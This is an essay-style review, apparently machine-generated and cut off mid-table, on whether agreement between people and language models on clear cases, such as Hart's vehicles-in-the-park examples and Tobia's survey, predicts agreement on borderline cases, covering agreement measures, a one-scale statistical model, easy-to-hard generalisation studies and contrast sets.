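# Whether agreement between people and language models on clear cases predicts agreement on borderline cases

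## Clear cases, borderline cases and how agreement is measured

People who apply a general rule agree about most cases and disagree about some. If a park bans vehicles, everyone agrees that the ban covers cars, but people disagree about whether it covers bicycles or mobility scooters. Current language models, which are programs trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word, also apply the ban to cars. It is less clear how well their agreement with people on clear cases like the car predicts agreement on borderline cases like the scooter.

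A case is clear when nearly all competent people agree on whether a word or rule applies to it, and borderline when competent, informed people disagree or hesitate. If a model matches people on every clear case, should we expect it to match them on borderline cases too? And since people disagree with each other on borderline cases, what would count as a match?

The question matters in practice because developers now write rules for AI models in ordinary words. The AI company Anthropic, for example, has trained models on feedback guided by a small set of written principles, a method that *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms* (Engel and McAdams, 2024) brings to lawyers' attention. Testing a model against such a rule requires cases with known answers, which are easiest to find where everybody agrees, so tests lean towards clear cases. Disputes, however, arise over borderline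 cases. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a law on stolen vehicles, which clearly covered cars, also covered an airplane. Similarly, if a rule forbids a model to give medical advice, people are more likely to argue about a user who asks whether a headache after a long flight is normal than about one who wants the model to choose a drug and a dose.

### Core, penumbra and open texture

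The park rule comes from *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, in which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a legal rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers an automobile, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles or airplanes. Hart argued that people could not communicate with general words unless those words had standard instances that no one doubts. These instances form a "core of settled meaning". Around it lies a "penumbra of debatable cases", which share some features with the standard instances and lack others. Hart did not conclude that rules are empty, since "even if there are borderlines, there must first be lines." Logic cannot settle a penumbral case, because logic only determines what follows once someone has classified the thing. Somebody has to decide how to classify it, and a rational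 decision takes the rule's aims into account.

The seventh chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961), *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, describes plain cases as familiar ones that keep recurring in similar contexts and on which people generally agree. Agreement is thus part of what makes a case plain. The chapter traces doubtful cases to situations that legislators did not consider. Legislators who ban vehicles from a park have cars, buses and motorcycles in mind, and they have decided that quiet in the park matters more than letting those in. They have not thought about electric toy cars, so until one turns up, nobody has chosen between the quiet and the children's pleasure.

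The American legal theorist Lon Fuller rejected even Hart's claim that the language of a rule settles the core cases. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, recounts Fuller's counterexample of a Second World War truck that local patriots want to set up in the park as a memorial. Fuller used it to argue that a rule's language never determines a legal outcome by itself. If he was right, people agree about an ordinary truck because they silently assume ordinary circumstances, but their verdicts can be counted whether or not he was right.

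The phrase "open texture" comes from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who wrote in German of the *Porosität der Begriffe*, the porosity of concepts. According to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023), William Kneale suggested the English version. Waismann published the idea in 1945 in a paper on verification, which Shapiro and Roberts quote at length in *Open Texture and Analyticity*. In one example, someone says that there is a cat next door, goes to look, and finds one, but the animal then grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. The meaning of "cat" does not settle whether it is still a cat, because nobody who taught or learned the word had such a thing in mind. Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" and "pink" are vague because people already use them in a fluctuating way. "Gold" has a steady use, but a metal might turn up tomorrow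 that passes every chemical test for gold and gives off a new kind of radiation. He therefore described open texture as "something like possibility of vagueness". Waismann thought that more exact rules can cure vagueness but cannot close every gap in advance.

Hart adopted Waismann's term "open texture" in 1961 and broadened it to cover borderline uncertainty in general, such as whether a bicycle is a vehicle. Waismann's narrower sense is more useful. He meant that unforeseen cases can always arise which a general word's meaning does not settle, and a bicycle is not an unforeseen case. Zeifert, in *Rethinking Hart*, reads Hart's version as anticipating prototype theory, the psychological theory that categories have better and worse examples (a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin). On that reading, we would expect people's agreement to decline gradually as objects become less typical,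 which a survey can test.

### Twenty-five possible vehicles

Hart relied on his own sense of English, whereas the legal scholar Tobia surveyed other people for *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020). Participants answered yes or no to questions such as "Is a car a vehicle?" about 25 objects. Some worked from a dictionary definition or samples of real usage, with an invented word in place of "vehicle", while others relied only on their ordinary understanding of the word. Engel and McAdams later published the exact percentages for the laypeople in this last group, which Tobia had shared with them. In that group, 97% said a truck was a vehicle, 67% said a bicycle was, 51% an electric wheelchair, 30% a toy car and 5% a pair of crutches. The consensus level of a case is the share of people who give the majority answer. It is 70% for the toy car and 95% for the crutches, because the majority answer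 for both was no.

Engel and McAdams attribute these figures to 2,835 respondents, which is misleading. Tobia divided those people among ten words and four methods, or about 71 for each combination. A separate experiment, which compared laypeople with law students and judges, had 201 lay participants across three methods, or 67 for each. All 25 percentages are whole multiples of 1/73 (the truck got 71 votes out of 73, the wheelchair 37), so about 73 people seem to have judged each object. That gives a 95% margin of error of roughly 11 points either way in the middle of the scale and less at the ends. The true figure for the bicycle probably lies between 56% and 77%. The sample is too small to show whether a majority would accept the wheelchair or the canoe (which 45% of respondents accepted).

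Some of the answers are plainly noise. One of the 25 items was "a vehicle", and 5 of 73 people said it was not a vehicle. Tobia suspects that a few participants answered carelessly or at random. "Nearly all" in the definition of a clear case therefore has to mean about nine in ten, because an online survey may never get much closer to unanimity.

A judge described in Hart's 1958 article shows why the middle of the scale matters. The judge thinks of a standard vehicle, picks out three of its features (normally used on land, able to carry a person, able to propel itself) and treats them as the whole meaning of the word. This judge agrees with everyone else about cars, buses and trucks, but would count an electric toy car as a vehicle and exclude bicycles and airplanes. In Tobia's survey, 70% of people rejected the toy car, 67% accepted the bicycle and 74% accepted the airplane. The toy car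 comparison is slightly inexact because the survey didn't specify a motor. Testing the judge only on cars and trucks would not have revealed these disagreements.

Tobia asked whether things were vehicles without mentioning a rule about vehicles. A person can believe that a wheelchair is a vehicle and also that no sensible ban on vehicles would keep it out of a park. Lee and Mouritsen, who defend the use of large text collections to find ordinary meaning, object in *The Corpus and the Critics* (2021) that answers given without context do not establish a baseline of truth. That seems fair as a point about law, but it matters less for a study of agreement, which needs only a record of how people divide on a question that a model can also answer. One item on Tobia's list did include some context. It was a nonfunctioning truck decorated as a war monument, close to Fuller's example, and only 66%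 called it a vehicle.

### Borderline, difficult and unfamiliar cases

People may split on a case because its answer is hard to find, rather than because the case is borderline. Engel and McAdams give several reasons why people's answers vary in almost any experiment, the first being that the task may be difficult and some people better at it than others. For example, if a park bans vehicles over 300 kilograms and visitors have to guess the weight of a golf cart, they may split evenly over whether it is allowed, but weighing the cart would settle the question. No measurement would settle whether a canoe is a vehicle, because everybody already knows what a canoe is and how it moves.

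We can tell a borderline case from a difficult one by giving people more information, time or expertise and seeing whether they converge. Tobia found that law students and judges divided over the canoe about as evenly as laypeople did. This evidence is suggestive at best, because legal training doesn't provide expertise about canoes and the 96 judges were spread over three methods. Philosophers of vagueness disagree about whether the canoe question might have a correct answer that no one can discover. Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, argues that Waismann never properly separated what a word's meaning leaves open from what its speakers do not know.

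Unfamiliar cases are of a kind that the judge has seldom or never met. They can be clear, and familiar cases can be doubtful, although Hart describes plain cases as the familiar ones. A truck of a make that went on sale this morning is new to everyone but clearly a vehicle. Bicycles are familiar to almost everyone, yet a third of Tobia's respondents would not call them vehicles. For a language model, familiarity presumably depends on how much of its training text concerned things of that kind. This need not match human experience, so a model could have difficulty with a case that people find easy.

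Because each person gave only a single yes or no, the percentages also don't show whether people disagreed with each other or were individually unsure. The 51% for the wheelchair could come from two confident groups who disagreed, or from 73 people who could each have answered either way.

### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of cases on which two judges (people or models) give the same verdict. It misleads when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose a park keeper and a model judge the same 100 cases, and each says "forbidden" five times, but never about the same case. They disagree on those ten cases and both allow the other 90, so their agreement rate is 90% even though they never agree that a case is forbidden.

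Chance-corrected agreement takes out what the judges' overall yes and no rates would produce by luck. The usual version for two judges, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement rate and p_e is the rate to expect from two judges who keep their overall proportions but scatter their verdicts over the cases at random. For the keeper and the model, p_e is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about −0.05. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than luck, so these two do slightly worse than luck. Krippendorff's alpha, which starts from disagreements and copes with missing answers and any number of judges, also comes out at about −0.05. Had each judge said "forbidden" 50 times, with the same ten disagreements, the agreement rate would still be 90% and kappa would be 0.8. A test of a rule that people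 seldom break will tend to resemble the first situation.

Both measures treat a verdict as all or nothing. Correlation across cases uses finer information. Each side gives every case a score, such as the percentage of yes answers, and the correlation measures how far the cases that score high on one side also score high on the other. This suits the idea of a latent scale, an unobserved quantity such as how vehicle-like a thing is, with each judge saying yes above some threshold. Tanswell and colleagues (2023) tried to measure such a scale directly in *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy*. They showed people two objects at a time, asked some of them which was the better example of a vehicle, and turned the choices into scores. However, correlation does not detect a shift in the threshold. In Tobia's first experiment, on ten objects, the percentages of yes answers from people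 who worked from samples of usage correlated at 0.73 with those from ordinary answers, although only about half of the people using samples counted a bus as a vehicle.

Agreement can be measured by the distance between two answer distributions, which on a yes or no question is the gap between two percentages. Among the professional judges in Tobia's study, 8.3% of those relying on their ordinary understanding called crutches a vehicle, compared with 32.3% of those using a dictionary definition, a distance of 24 points. The average distance across all 25 objects was 22.4 points. With more than two possible answers, the distance is half the sum of the gaps for each answer. Comparing case by case matters because pooling the cases can hide disagreement about particular ones. Engel and McAdams compared GPT-3.5's answers with Tobia's using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap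 between two cumulative distributions. The test pools the 25 percentages on each side, so it would find no difference if a model matched the human percentages but swapped those for the truck and the crutches.

All these numbers need a human baseline: how well one person agrees with other people on the same cases. If a share c of people give the majority verdict, two people drawn at random agree with probability c² + (1 − c)². Applied to Tobia's figures, the formula gives:

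| Object | Said it is a vehicle | Consensus level | Chance that two people agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| Bicycle | 67% | 67% | 56% |
| Wheelchair | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| Toy car | 30% | 70% | 58% |
| Crutches | 5% | 95% | 90% |

Nine of the 25 objects have a consensus level of 90% or more. Two people would agree 88% of the time on these nine objects and 63% of the time on the other sixteen. Fleiss's kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among many judges, is 0.74 for the nine and 0.25 for the sixteen. A model that agreed with a typical person 63% of the time would be doing as well as another human on the sixteen objects but badly on the nine.

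Where consensus is low, a judge can beat this baseline without reproducing the spread of people's answers. In the survey, 67% of people said yes to the bicycle and 33% said no. A judge who always gives the majority answer therefore agrees with a randomly chosen person 67% of the time, while two randomly chosen people agree only 56% of the time. But that judge says yes every time, 33 points more often than the people surveyed.

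## The view that agreement carries over to borderline cases

Suppose a person and a language model agree on whether cars, crutches and several hundred other clear cases are vehicles. One explanation is that both have learned what "vehicle" means. People learn the word from a limited number of examples, most of them clear, and can then judge whether a canoe or a golf cart is a vehicle, even if nobody has classified one for them. If a person uses the same concept to judge trucks and canoes, and the model has learned that concept, the model should classify canoes much as the person does.

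A language model could also match people on clear cases by following a cruder rule. For example, "anything with wheels" correctly includes cars and trucks, but it also includes office chairs and wheeled suitcases, which are clearly not vehicles. The more varied the clear cases are, the fewer cruder rules fit them all, and the more plausible it is that the model agrees with people because it shares their concept.

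This argument treats clear and borderline cases as parts of one range. In Tobia's survey, acceptance fell gradually from the truck to the crutches, which looks more like a single scale than two separate kinds of judgement.

### Two placements on one scale

Putting numbers on the idea shows what it predicts. Imagine a latent scale of how vehicle-like things are, on which a person places each case at some point h. Across cases, h follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About a fifth of cases then lie within 0.25 of zero, and about 5% lie further than 2 away from it. The language model places the same case at

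m = ρh + √(1 − ρ²) e

where e is another standard normal number, independent of h. It stands for everything in the language model's placement that has nothing to do with the person's. The factor √(1 − ρ²) gives m the same spread as h, which makes ρ (the Greek letter rho) the correlation between the two placements. At ρ = 1 they are identical, and at ρ = 0 they are unrelated. Each judge says yes when its own placement is above zero.

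Take a case that the person places above zero and therefore accepts. The language model accepts it too if ρh + √(1 − ρ²) e is above zero, which means that e has to be greater than −ρh/√(1 − ρ²). Because the bell curve is symmetric, the probability of that is Φ(ρh/√(1 − ρ²)), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below x. The same reasoning works for cases that the person rejects, so in general

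P(agree | h) = Φ(ρ|h| / √(1 − ρ²))

Here |h| is the distance of the case from the person's threshold. Three values of ρ give these agreement rates:

| Distance from the threshold | ρ = 0.97 | ρ = 0.90 | ρ = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 98% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 85% | 69% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 70% | 60% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All cases together | 92% | 86% | 75% |

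Agreement falls near the threshold even when two judges place cases almost identically. With ρ at 0.97, it drops from 100% on very clear cases to 84% at a distance of 0.25. A small difference in placement can easily change the verdict on a borderline case such as a wheelchair, but not on a clear one such as a truck. So if a language model agrees with someone on every clear case but only 70% of the doubtful ones, that is not yet a reason to think it has a different concept.

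The same formula applies to agreement between two people. Two randomly chosen people from Tobia's survey would agree about 72% of the time across all 25 objects. In the one-scale model, that corresponds to a ρ of about 0.64, which is lower than any value in the table. This estimate is rough because the 25 objects are not a random draw from a bell curve and some respondents answered carelessly. Still, it suggests that a language model with a ρ of 0.70 might agree with a typical person about as well as another person does.

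The one-scale model also implies that disagreements should be concentrated in the cases people find doubtful. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) found this pattern in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, where they had 13 language models repeat text coding from 14 political science studies.

To predict agreement on borderline cases, though, we need to know ρ. We can sometimes estimate it from clearer cases. If the agreement rate at a distance of 1 is 98%, the formula gives a ρ of about 0.90, which predicts 70% agreement at a distance of 0.25. Very clear cases are much less useful. At a distance of 2, a language model with a ρ of 0.90 disagrees with the person about once in 55,000 cases, and one with a ρ of 0.97 almost never does. No realistic test on such cases could distinguish the two models, although at a distance of 0.25 the first will agree with the person 70% of the time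 and the second 84%. Even a language model with a ρ of 0.70 has about an 8% chance of agreeing with the person on all of 100 cases at a distance of 2.

The table also assumes that both judges use the same threshold. Suppose ρ is 0.97 but the language model is slightly stricter, answering yes only above 0.3. It still agrees with the person on nearly every case at a distance of 2. It agrees on 99% of the cases that the person narrowly rejects (h = −0.25), but on only 41% of those that the person narrowly accepts (h = 0.25). The optimistic view therefore holds only if the thresholds also match.

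### Accuracy and agreement on the line

The one-scale model is only an assumption about how judgements work. Some older research on image classifiers suggests that performance in one setting can predict performance in another very precisely. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 classifiers, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. Each was trained on images from one source, then tested on new images from that source and on images from a different one.

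They plotted the two accuracies against each other after converting both with the probit function, the inverse of Φ. The points fell almost exactly on a straight line. Among 1,060 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in probit accuracy on a later reconstruction of the collection. For 162 classifiers of satellite images, tested on pictures from later years, it accounted for 98.4%. Accuracy was usually lower on the second set of images, but the first score predicted the size of the drop.

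A line of this kind is what the one-scale model predicts for language models that differ only in ρ. The probit of the agreement rate is |h| multiplied by ρ/√(1 − ρ²). Moving from cases at a distance of 2 to cases at a distance of 0.25 therefore divides the probit by eight, whatever ρ is. Miller and colleagues proved something similar for a simple artificial problem. A classifier has to separate two bell-shaped clouds of points with a straight boundary, and the new data change the distance between the clouds by a factor α and their spread by a factor γ. If the shift is otherwise in a random direction, then

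Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

and the approximation improves as the number of dimensions grows. A set of borderline cases would be like clouds that have moved closer together, with a small α.

The proof also implies that the line should fail when the spread of the new data differs in shape, and not just in size, from that of the old data. The line explained only 44% of the variation when the researchers added plain random noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs, but 93% when the noise had the same pattern of correlations as the photographs.

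The worst failure came from Camelyon17, a dataset in which classifiers have to find tumours in images of tissue samples from several hospitals. Classifiers that scored 95% on samples from the hospitals in their training data scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on samples from a new hospital. In that dataset, a high score on familiar cases was almost useless for predicting the score on new ones.

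Predicting accuracy from the line also requires knowing its slope. Miller and colleagues could calculate it because they had the correct labels for the new images. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, estimated it without those labels by measuring how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer. Where accuracy followed a line, agreement between the networks did too, with almost the same slope (0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement on the satellite images). This let them predict accuracy on new data with an average error of at most 2 percentage points. Where accuracy did not follow a line, as in Camelyon17, agreement did not either, so the lack of a line for agreement is a warning that accuracy may not follow one.

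Baek and colleagues used the agreement between networks to estimate how often the networks were right. It would be easy to try this with language models on borderline cases, but the result would be harder to interpret, because two models trained on much the same text could agree with each other about canoes and wheelchairs while both disagreeing with people.

### From easy questions to hard ones

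Studies of easy-to-hard generalisation measure how well a language model does on hard examples of a task after learning only from easy ones. These experiments concern training rather than agreement with people. They are relevant because, according to the optimistic view, the same ability produces both easy and hard verdicts, and training a model only on easy examples is a way to check that.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, mostly worked with Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters. In their main experiment, they put eight or ten solved examples into the prompt, either easy or hard, and then tested the model on hard questions only. The questions came from school science, high school and college STEM subjects, general knowledge and mathematical word problems. The researchers sorted them by measures such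 as school grade, expert rating and the number of reasoning steps. They reported the share of the possible improvement that easy examples achieved:

(Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

The measure compares a model's accuracy on hard questions when it is given easy examples, hard examples or none. If a model scored 50% without examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, the result would be 80%, because easy examples raised accuracy by 8 points and hard ones by 10.

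The results were usually between 70% and 100%, but lower when the gap in difficulty was very wide. On college STEM questions, examples from eighth-grade science recovered 74% of the improvement and examples from third grade 57%. The researchers suggest that a few examples bring out knowledge the model already has from earlier training, and that easy and hard examples do this about equally well. If they are right, this supports the idea of a single underlying ability. But the measure compares two kinds of training, so a model can score 100% and still have poor accuracy. The model still made more mistakes as the questions became harder.

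Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, used competition mathematics problems with official difficulty levels from 1 to 5. A 34-billion-parameter model trained on levels 1 to 3 solved 32.2% of a test covering all levels, compared with 35.4% after training on every level. They also trained separate evaluators on the easy problems to score solutions. When an evaluator helped to choose among 1,024 solutions to each problem, a model of the same size reached 52.5%. Part of that gain came from producing many solutions, since a majority vote among 256 of them, without an evaluator, gave between 43% and 46%. However, the evaluators helped particularly on the hard problems. This is encouraging for the optimistic view, because deciding whether a rule covers a case is more like evaluating a solution than producing one.

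The following year, *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) reported a less favourable result. The researchers ranked the questions in six datasets by how difficult they were for thousands of language models. They then divided each dataset into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest, and trained seven models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters on one group at a time. Training helped most with questions of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and some models did worse on distant groups than before the training. On one dataset of exam questions, a model trained on the easiest group improved on the neighbouring groups but did badly from about the middle of the range onwards.

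These studies may have disagreed for two reasons. Kordi and colleagues point out that earlier work mostly sorted questions by what people find hard, which had little to do with what the models found hard. A "hard" set could therefore contain many questions that were easy for a model. Kordi and colleagues also used ten levels of difficulty instead of two or three, so they could test larger gaps. Human consensus defines which cases are clear and which are borderline, so the human-based sorting in Hase and colleagues' experiments is the closer analogy here, even if it made the models' task easier than it looked.

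The training method may also matter. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's parameters so that it reproduces given answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compared several methods on problems that can be drawn as networks of points and links. Training on small networks improved performance on larger ones under every method except plain fine-tuning. The training method can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues got good results on three of their four datasets with a light form of fine-tuning.

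All of these experiments used questions with right answers. Hase and colleagues say that they needed reliable labels to evaluate the models, and that their results may not extend to questions that no amount of human effort can settle. This limit matters more for borderline cases than the disagreement about training does. Even a hard college physics question has a fixed answer, so a model that works it out will agree with every expert who has done the same. On whether a canoe is a vehicle, only the way people use the word could bring people and models to the same answer.

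Hase and colleagues also found that easy training data can be the better choice when hard data has more labelling errors than easy data, for example 20% against 10%. That is useful advice for physics, but Tobia's respondents split almost evenly over the electric wheelchair, and it would be strange to say that one side had made a labelling error. The experiments directly support the conclusion that competence extends from easy questions to difficult ones, but they support the same conclusion about borderline cases only by analogy.

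### The argument from vast training data

Some lawyers are optimistic for a more direct reason. Language models are trained on an enormous record of how people use words, so perhaps they can also predict how people would apply a word to a doubtful case. In *Generative Interpretation* (2024), the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman make the ambitious claim that models can "ascertain ordinary meaning in context, quantify ambiguity, and fill gaps" in contracts, as quoted critically by Waldon, Schneider and colleagues in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (2025). To fill a gap, a model has to go beyond the cases that the contract clearly covers.

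Judge Kevin Newsom set out the argument from training data in a separate opinion in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, a 2024 case before a US federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit. One question was whether installing a ground-level trampoline with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden border was "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Dictionaries did not settle it. Newsom had a clerk ask ChatGPT, which answered that installing such a trampoline could be part of landscaping. Google's chatbot Bard gave a less definite answer. Newsom argued that such answers deserve some weight because ordinary meaning depends on how ordinary people talk, and the models train on hundreds of billions of words, from novels to comment threads. The internet contains many uses of "landscaping" by professionals, advertisers, journalists and homeowners.

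Newsom suggested using this alongside dictionaries and the usual methods of interpretation, and raised several objections to it, including that it leaves out speech that never reaches the internet. The case could not show whether ChatGPT's answer was good, because the court decided it on another ground. The man had stated in his insurance application that he did not install recreational equipment. Newsom himself thought the work in the photographs did not look much like landscaping.

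The amount of text a model has seen does not by itself show that it will agree with people on borderline cases. A model may have seen the word "landscaping" millions of times but very few discussions of whether a trampoline counts. Most uses of a word probably concern its standard instances. Text also records what people call things more often than what they decline to call them, so the absence of a phrase is hard to interpret. Even people can have trouble judging cases from usage. Only about half of Tobia's participants who worked from samples of usage accepted the bus as a vehicle. Those samples were tiny next to a language model's training data, and more text may well solve that problem, but the bus is a clear case and more text may not help as much with borderline ones.

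Waldon and colleagues dispute other steps of the argument: that the training data reflect natural language use, that developers optimise chatbots to make correct statements about ordinary language, and that a chatbot can accurately summarise the text it learned from. They also found that tiny changes in a question could reverse a chatbot's judgement about ordinary meaning. These points don't rule out a high correlation between people's placements and a model's, but they do mean that the size of the training data is only a reason to expect one. The table above shows how much difference it makes whether ρ is 0.97 or 0.70.

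Newsom returned to the subject a few months later in *United States v. Deleon*, another case before the Eleventh Circuit (2024). A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier, and a longer sentence applied if the cashier had been "physically restrained". Newsom asked three chatbots for the ordinary meaning of the phrase, ten times each. The 30 answers differed in wording but shared what Newsom called a "common core", which was that restraint requires tangible force, through bodily contact or some object. Newsom found the variation reassuring, since people stopped in the street would also give slightly different definitions.

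But *Deleon* was a borderline case, at least among judges. Everyone agreed that a cashier tied to a chair would be physically restrained, but courts disagreed about whether a pointed gun and a command were enough. Judge Rosenbaum, in another opinion in the same case, counted at least five federal appeals courts that require more, and four that, like the Eleventh Circuit, do not. Newsom did not ask the chatbots about this disputed question. A footnote explains that he asked what the phrase means in general, unlike studies that asked models whether anyone had been restrained on the facts of a case.

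The definitions contain some hints, but some of these conflict. One answer from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, included blocking a person's path, which a robber can do without touching anybody. An answer from an OpenAI model on its least random setting excluded "verbal commands or psychological tactics". Both fit the common core well enough and would cover the cashier tied to the chair, but they might lead to different verdicts on the cashier at gunpoint. Parker Miller, in *Extraordinary Meaning* (2025), proposes to collect a large number of such definitions and then sort them by applying simple facts and some of the surrounding legal text. Applying the facts would at least produce verdicts on the disputed case to compare with people's.

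## The view that clear cases cannot tell rival rules apart

On the pessimistic view, the chatbots' definitions of "physically restrained" illustrate a general problem. A case is often clear because every plausible reading of a rule leads to the same verdict, and a model's verdict on such a case cannot show which reading the model follows.

The problem also arises with children. Lake and Murphy (2021), in *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines*, describe a child who correctly labels the cows on a farm but may still count goats as cows. Testing the child on more cows would never reveal this mistake, so the test has to include a goat.

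### Three rules for "vehicle"

Somebody might learn any of these three rules for the word "vehicle". Under the motor rule, a vehicle is anything that has a motor and carries people. Under the wheels rule, it is anything that carries people on wheels. Under the registration rule, it is anything registered for use on roads. All three rules cover a car, a bus, a truck and an ambulance, and none covers crutches, a zip line or a baby carrier. A judge who followed any one of them would get a perfect score on a test of those seven objects.

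The rules come apart on four other objects, all of which a majority in Tobia's survey called vehicles:

| Object | Majority | Motor rule | Wheels rule | Registration rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | yes | no | yes | no |
| Helicopter | yes | yes | no | no |
| Manual wheelchair | yes | no | yes | no |
| Golf cart | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Matches with the majority | | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

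If the helicopter has skids and the golf cart stays on the course, three judges with perfect scores on the clear cases would agree with the majority on half, three quarters and none of the borderline cases, respectively.

Probability theory explains why the perfect scores don't help. Let A and B be two of the rules, and let D be a judge's verdicts on the seven clear objects. Bayes' theorem gives

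P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

Both rules predict those verdicts with certainty, so the first fraction on the right is 1. The test therefore does not change the odds between the two rules, and testing more cars and crutches would not change them either.

Many different rules can fit the same clear cases. Nine of Tobia's 25 objects have a consensus level of at least 90%. A judge who sides with the majority on all nine could still answer yes or no on the other sixteen in 2¹⁶ (65,536) different ways.

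Some clear cases do separate the three rules. An office chair carries people on wheels and an elevator has a motor and carries people, but neither is a vehicle. A new car is a vehicle before anybody registers it. A tester could therefore refute all three rules using only clear cases. The dictionary definition that Tobia used, "a means of carrying or transporting something", fails in the same way, because it seems to cover a baby carrier. Participants who worked from samples of usage erred the other way, recognising typical vehicles such as cars better than less typical ones such as mopeds and airplanes. Tobia reports that verdicts from the two methods diverged from ordinary judgements by 20–35% on average, and by 80–100% for the hardest examples.

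But a refuted rule is easy to repair. Suppose the motor rule now also requires someone to steer, which excludes the elevator, and the wheels rule now also requires travel outdoors, which excludes the office chair. The repaired rules agree on every clear case above and still disagree about the bicycle and the helicopter. The optimistic view is right that varied clear cases eliminate crude rules, but I see no reason to expect them to leave only one rule.

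Machine-learning researchers call a closely related problem underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports, with examples from medical imaging, language processing and several other fields, that a single training procedure can produce many systems that score equally well on new examples from the same source as the training data but behave very differently in use. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) defines the degree of underspecification in terms of how many ways of fitting the same data lead to different predictions elsewhere. The tumour classifiers that did equally well at familiar hospitals but very differently at a new one look like an example of underspecification.

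### One scale and two thresholds

Two judges can also agree completely about what makes something a vehicle and differ only in how much of it they require. In the one-scale model, this happens when the person and the language model place every case at the same point, but the person says yes above 0 and the language model says yes above a higher threshold t. They then disagree only about cases between 0 and t. If no test item falls in that gap, they agree on every item, however wide the gap is.

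Suppose every test item lies further than 2 from the person's threshold. A language model with its threshold t at 0.1 and another with t at 1 both score 100%. On cases within 0.25 of the person's threshold, the first model agrees with the person about 80% of the time. The second rejects all of these cases, so it agrees only on the half that the person also rejects. Ten thousand more test items of the same kind would not distinguish the two models. But about 4% of all cases fall between 0 and 0.1, so a random sample of 100 cases from the whole scale has about a 98% chance of including at least one on which the person and the first model disagree.

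Of the items in Tobia's survey, one judge might accept everything down to the bicycle (which 67% of people accepted), while another might accept everything down to the toy car (30%). They would agree about trucks and crutches but disagree about the electric wheelchair, the canoe and the toy car.

If two judges differ only in their thresholds, the same judge is stricter in every disagreement, so the difference should be easier to correct than a difference in rules. A few borderline verdicts would show which judge is stricter, and an instruction to be more lenient might bring that judge into agreement with the other. No such instruction could reconcile the motor rule with the wheels rule, because the motor rule is stricter about bicycles and more lenient about helicopters.

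Current models respond to such instructions, but imperfectly. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four models that judged whether AI agents had acted safely. The models' verdicts shifted strongly when a lenient version of the policy replaced a strict one. But the models also changed some verdicts on clear items without good reason, and rewording a policy without changing its meaning could flip their verdicts.

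A model may also apply different thresholds to different kinds of case, and a good average score can hide this. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four models on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short texts labelled as hate speech or not. All four scored above 95% on balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and non-hateful texts. They then compared 421 sentence templates in which only the target group changed. One model, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. In 22 of the 30 templates where it made this mistake, its explanations described the statement about women as personal dislike or denied that it targeted a group, but cited group membership when the same sentence was about another group.

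Giving Hy4 the benchmark's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, reduced the gap only to 6.7 points, and that change was within the margin of error. So instructions may not be enough when the threshold varies from one kind of case to another. Most of these sentences were plainly hateful, so clear cases were enough to reveal the problem once Wang and Song had arranged them to test for it.

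### Small edits that change the answer

Language researchers faced a practical version of this problem before chatbots were common. Some questions in DROP, a reading test, ask which of two events in a passage happened first. The events usually appear in the order they happened, so on most of these questions, a model that always chooses the event mentioned first gives the same answer as one that understands the passage.

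Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed a remedy. Experts took existing test items and made small edits that usually changed the right answer, for example by swapping the dates of two events. A contrast set is a group of such close neighbours. The researchers built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a leading model of the time on each. Scores fell on all ten, by between 4.6 points and the 25.7 points lost on DROP. For four datasets, the researchers also tested themselves, on items that other members of the team had edited:

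| Task | Model, original | Model, edited | People, original | People, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
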